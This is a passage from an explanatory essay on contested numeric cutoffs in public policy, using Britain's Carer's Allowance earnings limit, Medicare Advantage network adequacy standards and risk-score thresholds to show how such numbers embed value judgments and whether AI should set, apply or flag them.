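# Contested Numeric Cutoffs in Public Decisions: Should AI Set, Apply or Flag Them?

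## What is a value-laden cutoff, and who gets to set it?

A cutoff is a number at which treatment changes. Governments use cutoffs to decide who receives a benefit, how far members of a health plan may have to travel to a doctor, and which files an inspector opens. Britain's Carer's Allowance, for example, pays £86.45 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person and who earn no more than £204 a week after tax and certain expenses. If two carers do the same work at home, one who earns £204 a week receives £4,495.40 over the year, while one who earns £204.01 receives nothing. Their wages differ by 52p a year, as Lanyon (2026) points out in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*.

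UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), a written answer from the minister Stephen Timms to a member of Parliament, explains that the government bases the £204 limit on 16 hours' work at the National Living Wage, the minimum wage for most adults. The multiplication is technical, but the government chose the 16 hours, and choosing 12 or 20 would put different carers over the limit. Timms also put the cost of the last big increase, in April 2025, at £500 million, and said the government expects over 60,000 more people to receive the allowance by 2029/30 as a result. A higher limit helps more carers but costs taxpayers more, and no amount of research on carers could establish how much extra spending that help is worth.

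That makes the limit a value-laden cutoff, because its right place depends heavily on facts but also on how people weigh competing interests. For example, a bridge's height determines which lorries will hit it, but someone still has to choose how much clearance the warning sign should leave. A more cautious sign forces some lorries to take long detours even though they would have fit.

In *Line-Drawing*, an essay for law students, Kerr (2020) imagines a committee designing unemployment benefits. One member wants the benefits to be generous, another wants them to be fair, and a third wants them to be simple to run. A fourth wants people to keep a reason to go back to work, and a fifth worries about the cost. They can all state their aims easily, but when somebody has to name a rule, it becomes clear whose aim gives way. Kerr also reports the criticism that asking where to draw the line makes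 a dispute about values look technical and small.

### Rules and standards

A bright-line rule is a fixed test, such as a number, that leaves the person applying it no discretion. A standard is a legal test that requires judgment in each case. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) uses the example of speed limits, where a ban on driving above sixty miles an hour is a rule and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard. The rule is easy to apply but fits its purpose badly near the cutoff, because it prohibits driving at sixty-five on a clear, empty road and allows driving at fifty-nine on ice.

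*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards, and most later writers start from its analysis. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out in advance that the speed limit should be sixty. A standard leaves that work until a case comes up, and then drivers, police and courts each have to decide what "unsafe" means. Which one is cheaper therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rule costs £1 million to write and £10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs £100,000 to write and £100 to apply. The rule costs £900,000 more at the start and saves £90 a case, so it pays for itself after 10,000 cases. For a question that arises only a dozen times, the standard would be much cheaper.

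Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is. He also separates whether a law is a rule from how detailed it is. A lawmaker who set one speed limit for ice, another for rain and another for heavy traffic would still have written a rule, so a crude fit is a fault of simple rules more than of rules in general.

On this account, a rule seems to suit Carer's Allowance, which had 903,000 paid claimants in England and Wales in 2023/24. But the £204 earnings limit is only partly a rule, because officials need judgment to decide which expenses a carer incurs "wholly, exclusively and necessarily" for work and may deduct, and whether to average earnings that go up and down. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), which the government commissioned, found that carers often knew the limit but had no way of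 knowing whether they were over it. The limit therefore didn't give them the certainty that Kaplow expects from a rule.

### Quantity, cutoff and consequence

People who object to a cutoff may object to the quantity it measures, to where it is set, or to the consequence of crossing it. In Carer's Allowance, the quantity is net weekly earnings, the cutoff is £204, and the consequence is losing the whole week's payment. Someone can object to any one of these and accept the other two.

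The first choice is which quantity to measure. If the limit is £204 a week, a carer who earns £150 one week and £250 the next is over it every other week. Averaged over the fortnight, her earnings are £200 a week and never cross it. She might think £204 a fair limit and still object to the way officials count. Others could object too, since two in five working recipients have hours that vary from week to week, according to the *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, the reply to Sayce from the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit. A deeper objection is that earnings are only a stand-in for what the government wants to know, which is whether someone really provides 35 hours of care. The more radical ideas that Sayce lists include a limit on hours worked, and no limit at all for people who can prove they provide the care.

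The cutoff itself caused trouble for a carer who worked 15 hours a week at the National Living Wage. One year the wage rose by 4.9 percent and the earnings limit by 2.5 percent, which put her 15p a week over the limit even though her job and her caring had not changed. The government has since tied the limit to the wage, which should prevent a repeat.

By the time the department noticed, she owed more than £2,000 because her earnings had exceeded the limit by less than £5 in total. Someone who thought the limit exactly right and the counting faultless could still find that consequence indefensible. As Sayce observes, tying the limit to wages moves the cliff edge but doesn't remove it.

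### Smooth and bumpy laws

Kolber, a law professor, calls a law smooth when a gradual change in the input brings a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. He calls it bumpy when a gradual change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes a large one, as with an ordinary light switch. Some American states lengthen the sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, and in Arkansas the addition can be ten years. Dealers 100 feet and 900 feet from the school face the same addition, while a dealer 1,001 feet away faces none.

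Whether a law is bumpy or smooth is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. The sixty-mile limit is a rule whether the fine is a flat $100, which is bumpy, or $10 for each mile an hour over the limit, which is much smoother. A ban on "unsafe" speeds is a standard, and it could carry either kind of fine.

Bumpiness does the most harm when nobody is sure where the line belongs. A small error in placing a smooth law makes each outcome slightly wrong, but the same error in a bumpy law can make a person lose years. Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that such errors are common because people often draw lines without knowing what follows from them. He asks the reader to imagine a hundred women lined up by height and mark where the "tall" ones begin. The reader can't do this sensibly without knowing what the women must be tall enough to do, such as reach a high shelf or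 play professional basketball.

American jurors face much the same task when they decide whether a driver who killed someone was ordinarily reckless, which is manslaughter, or extremely reckless, which is murder. Courts don't normally tell them what sentence either verdict brings. Kolber thinks they would do better if they knew, say, that manslaughter meant up to ten years and murder at least eleven, since they could then ask which range the driver deserved. The traditional reply is that sentencing is the judge's job, and that jurors who knew the penalty might acquit someone they believed guilty. That may be a reason not to tell a jury the penalty one defendant faces, but it's a poor reason for an official to set a number for everybody without knowing its consequences.

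Carer's Allowance probably involves a value-laden cutoff. Sayce found that the Department for Work and Pensions decides whether to treat a debt as possible fraud partly by its size. A cutoff based on size is much harsher for a benefit where a penny of extra pay can create £86.45 of debt every week than for one that shrinks gradually as earnings rise.

Still, as Kolber concedes, sharp lines have advantages. They can be cheap to administer, they give people notice, and they limit officials' discretion, which gives some protection against favouritism. One carer who lacked that protection told Sayce's review that she had asked whether her pension contributions would count as a deduction, and heard that "sometimes they do, sometimes they don't, depends who you get". But the point about favouritism supports rules over standards more than it supports bumpy laws over smooth ones. A fine of $10 for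 each mile per hour over the limit leaves a police officer no more room for favours than a flat $100 fine does.

Other doubts about smoothing are more fundamental. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, starts from the premise that punishment should closely follow culpability, but some of criminal law's effects are hard to adjust by degrees. A person either goes to prison or doesn't, and the stigma of a conviction tends to last. Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni, as summarised in the editors' *Introduction* to the same journal issue, argue that courts will go on giving either/or answers because cases that differ in several respects can't all be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. Tax law may be easier to smooth, since most of its inputs are already sums of money. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, argue that sliding scales are often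 feasible there and often serve the tax's purposes better.

A sliding scale still requires a value judgment, however, because someone has to choose the slope. In October 2026 the British government announced that from 2030-31 carers will lose £1 of allowance for each £1 they earn above the limit. On today's figures, and leaving other benefits aside, the allowance would run out at earnings of £290.45 a week. A carer earning between £204 and £290.45 would have a total income of £290.45, however many extra hours she worked. This is a real improvement, because working more would no longer leave her worse off, but she would gain no income from it. Withdrawing 50p for each £1 would let her keep half of what she earned above the limit. It would also extend payments to people earning up to £376.90 and cost the government more. Choosing between those slopes raises the same dispute over incentives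 and expense as choosing £204, and the point where the slope begins is still a cutoff.

A sliding scale is also harder to administer. Officials need an exact figure for every carer in the range where payments taper, rather than only for those near a cutoff. The department runs the benefit on two old computer systems and expects a full rebuild to take several years.

### From the statute to the code

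Kerr also asks who decides. On the conventional view, an elected legislature may draw a line more or less where it likes, because it has the consent of the governed. Courts and agencies have less freedom, because they must justify their lines by what the legislature or the constitution already provides. In practice, legislatures leave many numbers to others. Delegated judgment is a choice that a lawmaker has left to another body, which may pass it on to staff, a vendor or software.

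The £204 itself is near the top of this chain and is public. Ministers announce it, newspapers print it, and an MP who asked in August 2026 whether the government had considered raising it got an answer within two weeks. Agencies that set numbers by formal regulation also publish them, and in the United States they usually invite public comment first.

The averaging period was decided at a lower level. Regulations from 1996 allow officials to average fluctuating earnings, but the wording is so broad that the department and the tribunals have read it in several ways. In 2020 the department issued operational guidance that left its staff much less room for averaging, and staff told Sayce that they now almost never averaged earnings. The government still told carers on its website that averaging was possible, without naming a period. Sayce concluded that the guidance was inconsistent with the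 regulations. The department has since accepted that its guidance on averaging misstated the law from 2015 until the summer of 2025. A carer could challenge the decision in her own case, first with the department and then before a tribunal, but she would have had to suspect that it resulted from guidance she had never seen.

The tax authority sends the department an alert when a carer's pay seems too high. Between 2019 and 2024, the department examined only about half of these alerts, and an algorithm chose which ones. Its designers had aimed it at the alerts likely to uncover the most overpayment, because the department had financial targets and could meet them by examining half the alerts. So somebody had in effect set a cutoff for which alerts were worth opening, and that cutoff determined whose debts went on growing. A carer whose alert went unopened had nothing to appeal against, because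 no official had made a decision about her.

When an agency buys its software, a contractor's engineers add another step. They have to translate the regulation into code and fill in whatever its wording leaves out. The public can usually read the regulation but seldom the code, and the contractor may treat the settings as a trade secret. As a rough guide, a number gets harder to see and contest with each step away from the legislature, though an affected person can often still challenge the result in her own case if she learns of it.

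### Three roles for AI

AI can play three roles in this chain. It can set a cutoff by choosing the number, such as 16 hours or the 50p slope. It can apply a cutoff by sorting cases with a number that somebody has already chosen. Or it can flag one by telling the responsible person that the number contains a contested choice. For example, it might alert an official that a carer is over the limit on a weekly count but under it on a monthly one, and that the regulations don't settle which to use.

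Much of the software that governments use produces a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person or case. Suppose the department's software scored each tax alert for the chance of a real overpayment, and officials opened every alert above 60 percent. Some of those alerts would involve no overpayment. These are false positives, cases where someone acts without needing to. Others below 60 percent would be false negatives, real overpayments that nobody looked at. Raising the cutoff produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so where to set it depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. An official who can open an alert that scored 40 percent, or close one that scored 80, has an override, which is the power to replace the result that a rule or algorithm gives.

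Setting a cutoff and applying it are harder to separate in a working system than on paper. A program that applies the £204 limit to a carer with irregular shifts has to use some averaging period. If the regulations leave the period open and nobody in the department has picked one, the programmer's default determines who gets paid.

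## How were the cutoffs for an adequate health-care network chosen?

Britain's rules for carers did not specify the averaging period, and officials filled that gap out of public view. The American rule on how far a health plan may make people travel has fewer such gaps, because the agency in charge wrote most of the numbers into a regulation and publicly explained many of them.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. Many of them join Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits for a fixed payment per member. Most of these plans contract with a limited network of doctors and hospitals. A network is adequate if it has enough of them close enough to the plan's members. Congress set only a general standard, which lets an insurer choose its doctors if benefits are "available and accessible with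 reasonable promptness to each individual" who joins.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, turned that standard into numbers. It issued them as guidance for years, then wrote them into a regulation, 42 CFR 422.116, and published its reasons in the Federal Register (2020). CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, has the text as of February 2026. Amendments since 2020 have added three kinds of mental health provider and an exception for nursing-home plans, among other things, but have not changed the main percentages.

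### Sorting counties and measuring trips

CMS sorts counties into five types by population and density. From most to least crowded, they are "large metro", "metro", "micro", "rural" and "counties with extreme access considerations", which have fewer than ten people per square mile. For each type of county and each of 43 kinds of doctor and facility, the regulation sets a maximum travel time in minutes and a maximum distance in miles, officially called time and distance standards. A plan passes for a specialty if a large enough share of the county's Medicare population lives within these limits of at least one provider in the plan's network.

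| County type | Primary care | Cardiology | Acute hospital | Share who must live within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large metro | 10 min, 5 miles | 20 min, 10 miles | 20 min, 10 miles | 90% |
| Metro | 15 min, 10 miles | 30 min, 20 miles | 45 min, 30 miles | 90% |
| Micro | 30 min, 20 miles | 50 min, 35 miles | 80 min, 60 miles | 85% |
| Rural | 40 min, 30 miles | 75 min, 60 miles | 75 min, 60 miles | 85% |
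| Extreme access | 70 min, 60 miles | 95 min, 85 miles | 110 min, 100 miles | 85% |

In the hospital column, the time limit is longer for micro counties than for rural ones, though the distance limit is 60 miles for both. CMS may have assumed faster roads in rural counties (48 miles an hour, against 45 in micro counties), so the difference may not be the misprint it appears to be.

The boundaries between county types are also cutoffs, and they make the rule bumpy in Kolber's sense. A county of 60,000 people with 99 people per square mile is micro, and a plan there needs a primary care doctor within 20 miles of 85 percent of the Medicare population. At 100 people per square mile, the same county is metro, and the plan needs a doctor within 10 miles of 90 percent of that population.

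The regulation assigns no type to a county with fewer than 10,000 people and between 10 and 50 people per square mile. CMS publishes the limits for every county each year, so these counties presumably get a type, most likely rural.

CMS based the limits largely on how people already get care. Another regulation ties adequacy to the "prevailing community pattern of health care delivery", and CMS says it spent nine years refining the limits, adjusting some when the supply of doctors changed. This approach keeps the limits attainable for insurers, which can only sign up doctors who are available. But it also means that an hour's drive counts as adequate where doctors are scarce and people already drive that far. CMS can use travel data to measure how far people go to see a family doctor, but the data alone can't settle whether 60 miles is acceptable.

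### A county with 8,000 people on Medicare

Suppose 8,000 people in a micro county have Medicare. A plan must have a cardiologist within 50 minutes and 35 miles of 85 percent of them, or 6,800 people, so up to 1,200 may live outside those limits. If the plan also contracts with a cardiologist who sees patients by video, a ten-point telehealth credit lowers the requirement to 75 percent, and up to 2,000 people may live outside the limits.

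Some states have certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital or clinic to get the state's permission before it opens or expands. In those states, CMS can add another ten points because the laws limit how many providers an insurer could sign. With both credits, 2,800 of the 8,000 may live outside the limits.

An insurer applying to enter a county gets a further ten-point credit while CMS considers the application. The credit ends when the contract year begins. HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, reports that CMS began checking networks at the application stage because insurers had been asking to drop counties after bidding, once they realised their networks were too thin.

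These calculations cover everyone on Medicare in the county rather than the plan's own members, so a plan could pass even if most of its members lived in the far corner. CMS also tests each specialty separately and doesn't combine the results, so the same 1,200 people could live too far from the cardiologist, the neurologist and the hospital. Once a plan reaches 85 percent, the regulation doesn't limit how far away the remaining people can live, so 90 miles is treated the same as 36.

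The plan also needs a minimum number of doctors. For primary care in a micro county the ratio is 1.42 per 1,000 people, but CMS doesn't apply it to all 8,000. It applies it to the share of them that an unusually large plan would enrol, which it defines as the share that 95 percent of plans fall below. In 2020 that share ran from 7.3 percent in large metro counties to 14.5 percent in the emptiest ones. Assuming 12 percent for this county, the calculation is:

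- 8,000 × 0.12 = 960 people to cover
- 960 × 1.42 ÷ 1,000 = 1.36, which CMS rounds up to 2 doctors

Any share up to 8.8 percent would require one doctor, while applying the ratio to all 8,000 people would require twelve. Every other medical specialty requires one doctor in a county of this size, because the ratios are so small that the result rounds up to one. CMS used to let insurers supply their own enrolment forecasts, but switched to the 95th-percentile figure to have one objective measure for everybody. The figure is fairly cautious, since most plans are smaller, but another percentile would have been just as objective.

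### Loosening a limit

If a county has too few doctors for plans to meet a limit, CMS can loosen the limit for that specialty in that county, which it calls customization. Software maps the known doctors against a sample of where people on Medicare live and finds the distance within which 90 percent of them would have at least one doctor. CMS rounds this distance up to the next multiple of five, so 51.2 miles becomes 55, and multiplies the result by a factor for the county type to get the limit in minutes. A plan in a rural county then has to reach only 85 percent of people within the distance CMS calculated for 90 percent.

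CMS may customize the regulation's limits only by raising them. If a dozen cardiologists move into the example county, the limit stays at 35 miles unless CMS amends the regulation. A commenter asked CMS to let health plans give feedback on customized limits, but CMS saw no need for comment in advance, partly because the changes only make it easier for insurers to comply. That is a good reason not to consult insurers, but it does little to justify leaving out the people who would have to drive farther.

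CMS can also drop a specialty from a year's review by leaving it out of an annual data file. A few commenters wanted CMS to propose such removals publicly first, but it refused that too. The regulation is public and detailed, but some of the decisions that matter most to a particular county appear in a file that few patients are likely to read.

Software does most of the checking as well. Insurers upload tables of their doctors and hospitals to CMS's Network Management Module, which tests them against the travel limits and minimum numbers. Insurers can run the same test beforehand. The software only applies cutoffs that officials have set. It comes closer to setting them in customization, where it calculates the new distance, but officials wrote the formula and decide when to use it.

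A plan that fails can ask for an exception, and officials review those requests by hand. The insurer must show that the missing providers aren't available and that it has contracted with others whom most members can reach. CMS generally doesn't accept a failure to agree on terms with a doctor as a reason, presumably because any insurer could cause one by offering too little.

An order by CMS (2024) describes the case of Longevity Health Plan, which serves nursing-home residents in North Carolina and wanted to expand into more counties. The company argued that clinicians treat its members where they live, so outside specialists expect few visits and see little reason to sign contracts. Its network failed the automated check, officials rejected its exception requests, and a hearing officer upheld the denial.

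CMS had already adopted a new exception for plans of this kind, but it had not taken effect. Longevity warned that perhaps a third of the current residents would die before it did. In September 2024 a senior CMS official, Jonathan Blum, agreed that the denial had followed the rules but set it aside in the residents' interest. He told CMS to assess the application under the new exception.

That was effectively an override, and probably a sensible one, obtained by an insurer. Insurers can contest a failed test. Someone who lives among the 15 percent can complain to CMS or ask her plan to cover a doctor outside the network, but she has no comparable way to contest a test that the network passed.

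### Why 90 percent became 85

Until the 2020 rule, plans had to reach 90 percent of people in every type of county. CMS then cut the share to 85 percent in micro, rural and extreme-access counties, calling this "a modest reduction of 5 percent". In the example county, the change raised the number of people who may live outside the limits by half, from 800 to 1,200.

CMS said it wanted to encourage insurers to offer more plans in rural areas. It explained in the Federal Register that these areas have fewer doctors, particularly specialists, and that other programmes have lower requirements there. It also reported that plans that failed the test often reached between 80 and 89 percent of people. It estimated that after the cut, 96 contracts, about 14 percent of those operating in these counties, would no longer need to request an exception.

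The shortage of rural doctors and the clustering of failed plans between 80 and 89 percent can both be checked against data, but they don't establish that the cutoff should be 85. A cutoff of 80, which a few commenters requested, would have let more plans pass, and CMS could have kept pressure on insurers to sign more specialists by staying at 90 and continuing to grant exceptions. CMS can use the figures on failed plans to work out how many insurers would pass at a given cutoff, but not how much farther patients would travel or whether anyone's health would suffer. Its explanation of the change doesn't estimate either effect.

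The precedents don't determine the number either. New Jersey's Medicaid programme, the state-run insurance for people on low incomes, uses 85 percent outside cities, but only for primary care, while CMS applied it to every specialty. Medicare's drug plans must have a pharmacy close enough to 90 percent of people in cities and suburbs but only 70 percent in rural areas, which would have supported a much lower cutoff. Tennessee's Medicaid programme requires access within 60 miles for 60 percent of members and within 90 miles for all of them. CMS cited Tennessee as an example of flexibility but didn't adopt the outer limit.

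Many commenters supported the change, and some wanted it for cities as well. Opponents feared that insurers would have less reason to contract with specialists and that some rural communities would lose access to essential services. CMS said it did not believe this would happen. Plans would still need at least one provider of each type within reach of somebody in the county, and when the network falls short, they must cover out-of-network care at in-network prices to the patient. The out-of-network rule helps when a suitable doctor nearby hasn't signed with the plan, but it does much less for a patient who has no such doctor nearby or doesn't know that she can ask.

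These arguments reflect competing interests that data cannot rank. A lower cutoff may bring more plans to a rural county, which helps residents who want one. It mainly harms members who join and then find that the plan's nearest neurologist is two hours away. A stricter cutoff may leave residents with fewer plans to choose from, but they would still have traditional Medicare.

Doctors also have a stake in the cutoff, because if a plan can't pass without the county's only cardiologist, that cardiologist can charge more. CMS had heard complaints that providers in concentrated markets might use the network rules to demand prices well above Medicare's usual rates. Someone has to weigh these competing interests, so the 85 percent cutoff is value-laden. It may also be reasonable, but CMS's facts did more to narrow the range of sensible cutoffs than to establish a single one.

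The Center for Medicare Advocacy listed the changes under the heading "weakened" requirements, while CMS said in a fact sheet, which InsuranceNewsNet reposted, that it had "strengthened" them by writing its method into regulation and supporting more plan options in rural areas. CMS presented the cut partly as a trial, promising to observe its effects and perhaps adjust the percentage again. The percentage was still 85 in February 2026.

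CMS chose the ten-point telehealth credit in much the same way. It reasoned that a doctor on video adds to a network but should count for less than one whom patients can visit, and that ten points would make a difference because so many of the plans that failed were in the 80s. The first reason is a judgment about care, and the second is again about how many insurers would pass.

CMS first proposed the credit for five specialties and left out primary care, reasoning that people need a primary care doctor they can see in person. CMS (2020) included primary care in the final rule it announced that May. The covid pandemic had begun in the meantime, which may explain the change. Fifteen specialties now qualify.

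CMS abolished the cutoff for outpatient dialysis centres. It had proposed to keep travel limits while inviting views on alternatives, but it then replaced the limits with an attestation, a signed statement from the insurer that its network is adequate. CMS expected this to encourage home dialysis and lower prices. Many commenters had warned that insurers would use the freedom to build networks that deterred people with kidney failure, who would gain the right to join Medicare Advantage in 2021. Others pointed out that home dialysis is difficult for people with insecure housing or nobody to help them. CMS replied that its general access rules and the ban on discrimination would still protect these patients. Deciding whether to have a number at all was probably a bigger decision than moving it from 90 to 85.

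### Other answers to the same question

States that regulate health plans have set quite different cutoffs. NC Medicaid's *Standard Plan Network Adequacy Standards* (2021) requires two primary care providers, rather than one, for at least 95 percent of members. In a rural county they must be within 30 minutes or 30 miles. Of the 8,000 people in the example, at most 400 could be outside the limits, compared with 1,200 under the federal rule. But the state rule is looser in other respects, because it allows 30 miles, compared with the 20 that CMS allows in a micro county, and it counts a provider who is within either the time or the distance limit. Comparing only the percentages can therefore give the wrong ranking.

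Tennessee requires that every member have access within 90 miles, which protects the people a percentage cutoff would leave out. But one remote household could make a plan fail, so such a rule needs either a generous distance limit or a good exceptions process.

The Texas legislature took over this decision for one common type of plan by writing the maximum travel times and distances into a statute (text on Counsel Stack). The statute uses the five federal county types as they stood on 1 March 2023, so CMS can't change Texas law by redrawing its categories. Elected lawmakers are answerable for the limits in a way that the compilers of an annual data file are not, but they are also likely to be slower to correct them.

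Medicaid's federal rules have changed what is measured as well as the cutoff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), states had to set time and distance standards for listed types of provider, but each state chose its own limits. A 2020 rule loosened this, and the later text on FindLaw requires only a "quantitative network adequacy standard". A state can now use a measure such as doctors per thousand members instead of travel time or distance. *Variation in Network Adequacy Standards in Medicaid Managed Care* (2022) found that most states still used time and distance, with limits that differed widely by region and specialty.

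In 2024 CMS added maximum waiting times for appointments to the Medicaid rules. As adopted, the change gave states until July 2027 to start enforcing them. Medicare Advantage plans already have waiting-time standards for primary care and mental health. They must offer an appointment within 7 business days to someone who needs attention but isn't an urgent case, and within 30 business days for routine care. These standards are in a separate regulation and aren't part of the map test.

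In May 2026 a federal rule stopped requiring states that run their own insurance marketplaces, where people without employer or government coverage buy plans, to match the federal travel limits. The rule still requires plans to contract with at least 35 percent of the "essential community providers" in their area, which are clinics and hospitals that mainly treat people on low incomes. The government had proposed lowering this cutoff to 20 percent. In an area with 20 such providers, a plan must contract with at least seven, and the proposal would have reduced that to four.

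### Networks that pass on paper

In 2020 some commenters urged CMS to measure whether doctors were accepting new patients and how soon they could see them. CMS said it would consider doing so in the future. It defended its existing method partly on the grounds that it could test hundreds of plans efficiently every year. That is a serious advantage, but it means CMS chose what to measure partly by how easy it was to check. A doctor's address is easier to check than the availability of her appointments, which can change within a week.

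The health department's inspector general has examined what the map does not show, focusing on mental health and addiction treatment. HHS OIG's *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans Have Limited Behavioral Health* (2025) covered ten counties, five urban and five rural, in five states. Open Minds, a consultancy, reports that inspectors looked at four Medicare Advantage plans and two Medicaid plans in each county, 60 in all. According to the Rural Health Information Hub, they compared the providers in each plan's 2023 network with records of the care members received.

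Many of the networks contained only a limited part of the local workforce, and many also listed inactive providers, who had not treated the plan's members. Fierce Healthcare reports that 72 percent of these inactive providers shouldn't have been listed at all, in some cases because nobody was working at the address given. The inspectors picked the counties for variety, so the figure isn't a national rate. Inaccurate lists are still a serious problem for a test that relies on them, since a psychiatrist who left years ago could help a plan pass.

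Correct listings would solve only part of the problem. In HHS OIG's *Availability of Surveyed Behavioral Health Providers to Treat New Patients* (2025), inspectors asked providers whether they could take new patients with Medicare or Medicaid. About one in four of those who could had a wait of more than 30 days, according to Becker's Behavioral Health, a trade publication. One in four of the providers with full caseloads had stopped accepting such patients. The providers reported their own availability, so callers posing as patients might have fared worse.

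Availability was about equally poor in cities and rural areas. CMS allows a psychiatrist to be up to 10 miles away in a large metro county and up to 60 in a rural one, but in either place the bigger obstacle may be that the psychiatrist has no room for new patients.

The disagreement is mostly about which quantity to use in numerical rules. The inspectors still support such rules and have urged CMS to use network adequacy standards to bring more mental health providers into plans. *State Parity Gold Standards* (2026), from the Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group, also treats quantitative standards as the model for states.

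For 2026, California DMHC, the state's managed care regulator, uses a test that is closer to actual care, checking counselling networks against treatment records. A network passes if at least 20 percent of its counselling professionals treated members during the period, or if at least 10 percent of its members received counselling. A plan can't meet either cutoff just by listing names. But someone still had to choose the 20 and 10 percent figures, and a network could pass even if four out of five of its listed counsellors treated nobody.

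## What value judgment does a cutoff on a risk score contain?

If a risk score is calibrated, so that about 20 percent of the people with a score of 20 percent have the outcome, simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much worse one kind of mistake must be than the other for a given cutoff to be the best choice. By contrast, nobody can tell from the 85 percent cutoff for rural health plans how CMS weighed longer journeys against a wider choice of plans.

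In this invented example, a health service is looking for a disease among 1,000 people. Its software puts 600 of them at 5 percent risk, 300 at 15 percent and 100 at 40 percent. The score is calibrated, so 30 people in the first group have the disease, 45 in the second and 40 in the third, or 115 in all. Only a biopsy can show who they are, and biopsies are painful and occasionally cause injury. The service offers one to everyone whose risk is above a cutoff.

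### The cost ratio

For someone whose risk is p, a biopsy is a mistake if she is healthy, which has probability 1 − p. Call the cost of this false positive C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake if she is ill, which has probability p. Call the cost of this false negative C_FN. On average, then, a biopsy costs (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing costs p × C_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when doing nothing would cost more, which happens when

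p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed disease is 4 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the cutoff should be 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If it is 9 times as bad, the cutoff should be 10 percent.

The formula also gives the cost ratio that a cutoff implies. At a 20 percent cutoff the ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, and at a 10 percent cutoff it is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) trace the formula to medical papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. Elkan derived it again for machine learning in 2001.

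With a 20 percent cutoff, the service offers 100 biopsies, finds 40 cases, misses 75 and raises 60 false alarms. With a 10 percent cutoff, it offers 400 biopsies, finds 85 cases, misses 30 and raises 315 false alarms. The lower cutoff finds 45 more cases but raises 255 more false alarms, about 5.7 for each extra case. Researchers can measure how often biopsies cause injury and how much early treatment helps, but no data can establish whether sparing one person a late diagnosis is worth putting five or six healthy people through a biopsy.

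Someone who thinks a missed disease is more than 5.7 times as bad as a needless biopsy should prefer the 10 percent cutoff, and someone who thinks it is less bad than that should prefer 20 percent. An outsider who saw only which people got biopsies couldn't work out the exact ratio, because any cutoff between 5 and 15 percent would select the same 400 people. The outsider could infer only that the implied ratio is between 5.7 and 19.

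The cost of a mistake should be measured against the right decision for the same person, and this is easy to get wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider a judge who can jail a defendant before trial to prevent a crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the cutoff should be 50 percent. Putting "twice as bad" straight into the formula would give 33 percent, because that ignores the cost of detaining a defendant who would have committed a crime. A judge who releases him loses the benefit of preventing the crime but saves the cost of jailing him, so the net loss equals the cost of one needless detention.

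### Technical defaults

People who build software often choose a cutoff without discussing how bad one mistake is relative to the other. A common default is to act when the risk exceeds 50 percent, which implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. Dominitz and Manski call this a convention and think it has a clear justification only if the mistakes are equally bad and the predictions are right. Nobody in the example has a risk above 50 percent, so the service would offer no biopsies and miss all 115 cases. It would still be right about 88.5 percent of people, compared with 86.5 percent for the 20 percent cutoff and 65.5 percent for the 10 percent cutoff.

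Youden's index, a popular alternative in medicine, is the share of ill people the test detects minus the share of healthy people who get a false alarm. It is 74 − 36 = 38 points for the 10 percent cutoff and 35 − 7 = 28 for the 20 percent cutoff, so by this measure 10 percent is better. Giving the two shares equal weight implies a value judgment. Because there are 885 healthy people and only 115 ill ones, missing one case lowers the index as much as 7.7 false alarms do. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, the implied ratio would be 99, even though a missed diagnosis is no worse for a patient when the disease is rarer.

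The F1 score is twice the number of cases found, divided by the number of people flagged plus the number who are ill. In the example it is 80 ÷ 215, or 0.37, at the 20 percent cutoff and 170 ÷ 515, or 0.33, at the 10 percent cutoff. Someone using F1 to choose between the two cutoffs would therefore pick 20 percent, rather than the 10 percent they would pick using Youden's index.

Maximizing F1 also implies a cost ratio. Flagging one more person with risk p adds 2p to the top of the F1 fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score only if p is more than half the current F1. The best cutoff is therefore half the model's highest possible F1. Here that is 18.6 percent, which implies a ratio of 4.4. If engineers improved the model until its best F1 was 0.8, the cutoff would rise to 40 percent and the ratio would fall to 1.5, even though the disease and the biopsy would be no less harmful.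 Because F1 can't exceed 1, its cutoff can't exceed 50 percent, which makes it a poor guide wherever acting wrongly is worse than failing to act, as many people believe is true of punishment.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, give F1 and balanced accuracy as examples of measures that developers conventionally maximise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill people who are flagged and the share of healthy people who are not, and maximising it always gives the same cutoff as maximising Youden's index. Either measure may be sensible for comparing two models during development, but it is a problem to use the resulting cutoff for real decisions without asking what value judgment it implies.

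Expert committees can also leave the reasoning behind a cutoff unexplained. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, recommends some form of preventive treatment for women whose predicted chance of breast cancer within five years is above 1.7 percent. On the simple formula, that implies a cost ratio of about 58. Dominitz and Manski searched the documentation for the reasoning behind 1.7 percent and found none. The ratio may be reasonable, but a woman who particularly dreads the treatment's side effects can't tell whether the committee weighed them as she would.

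### Cutoffs set by capacity

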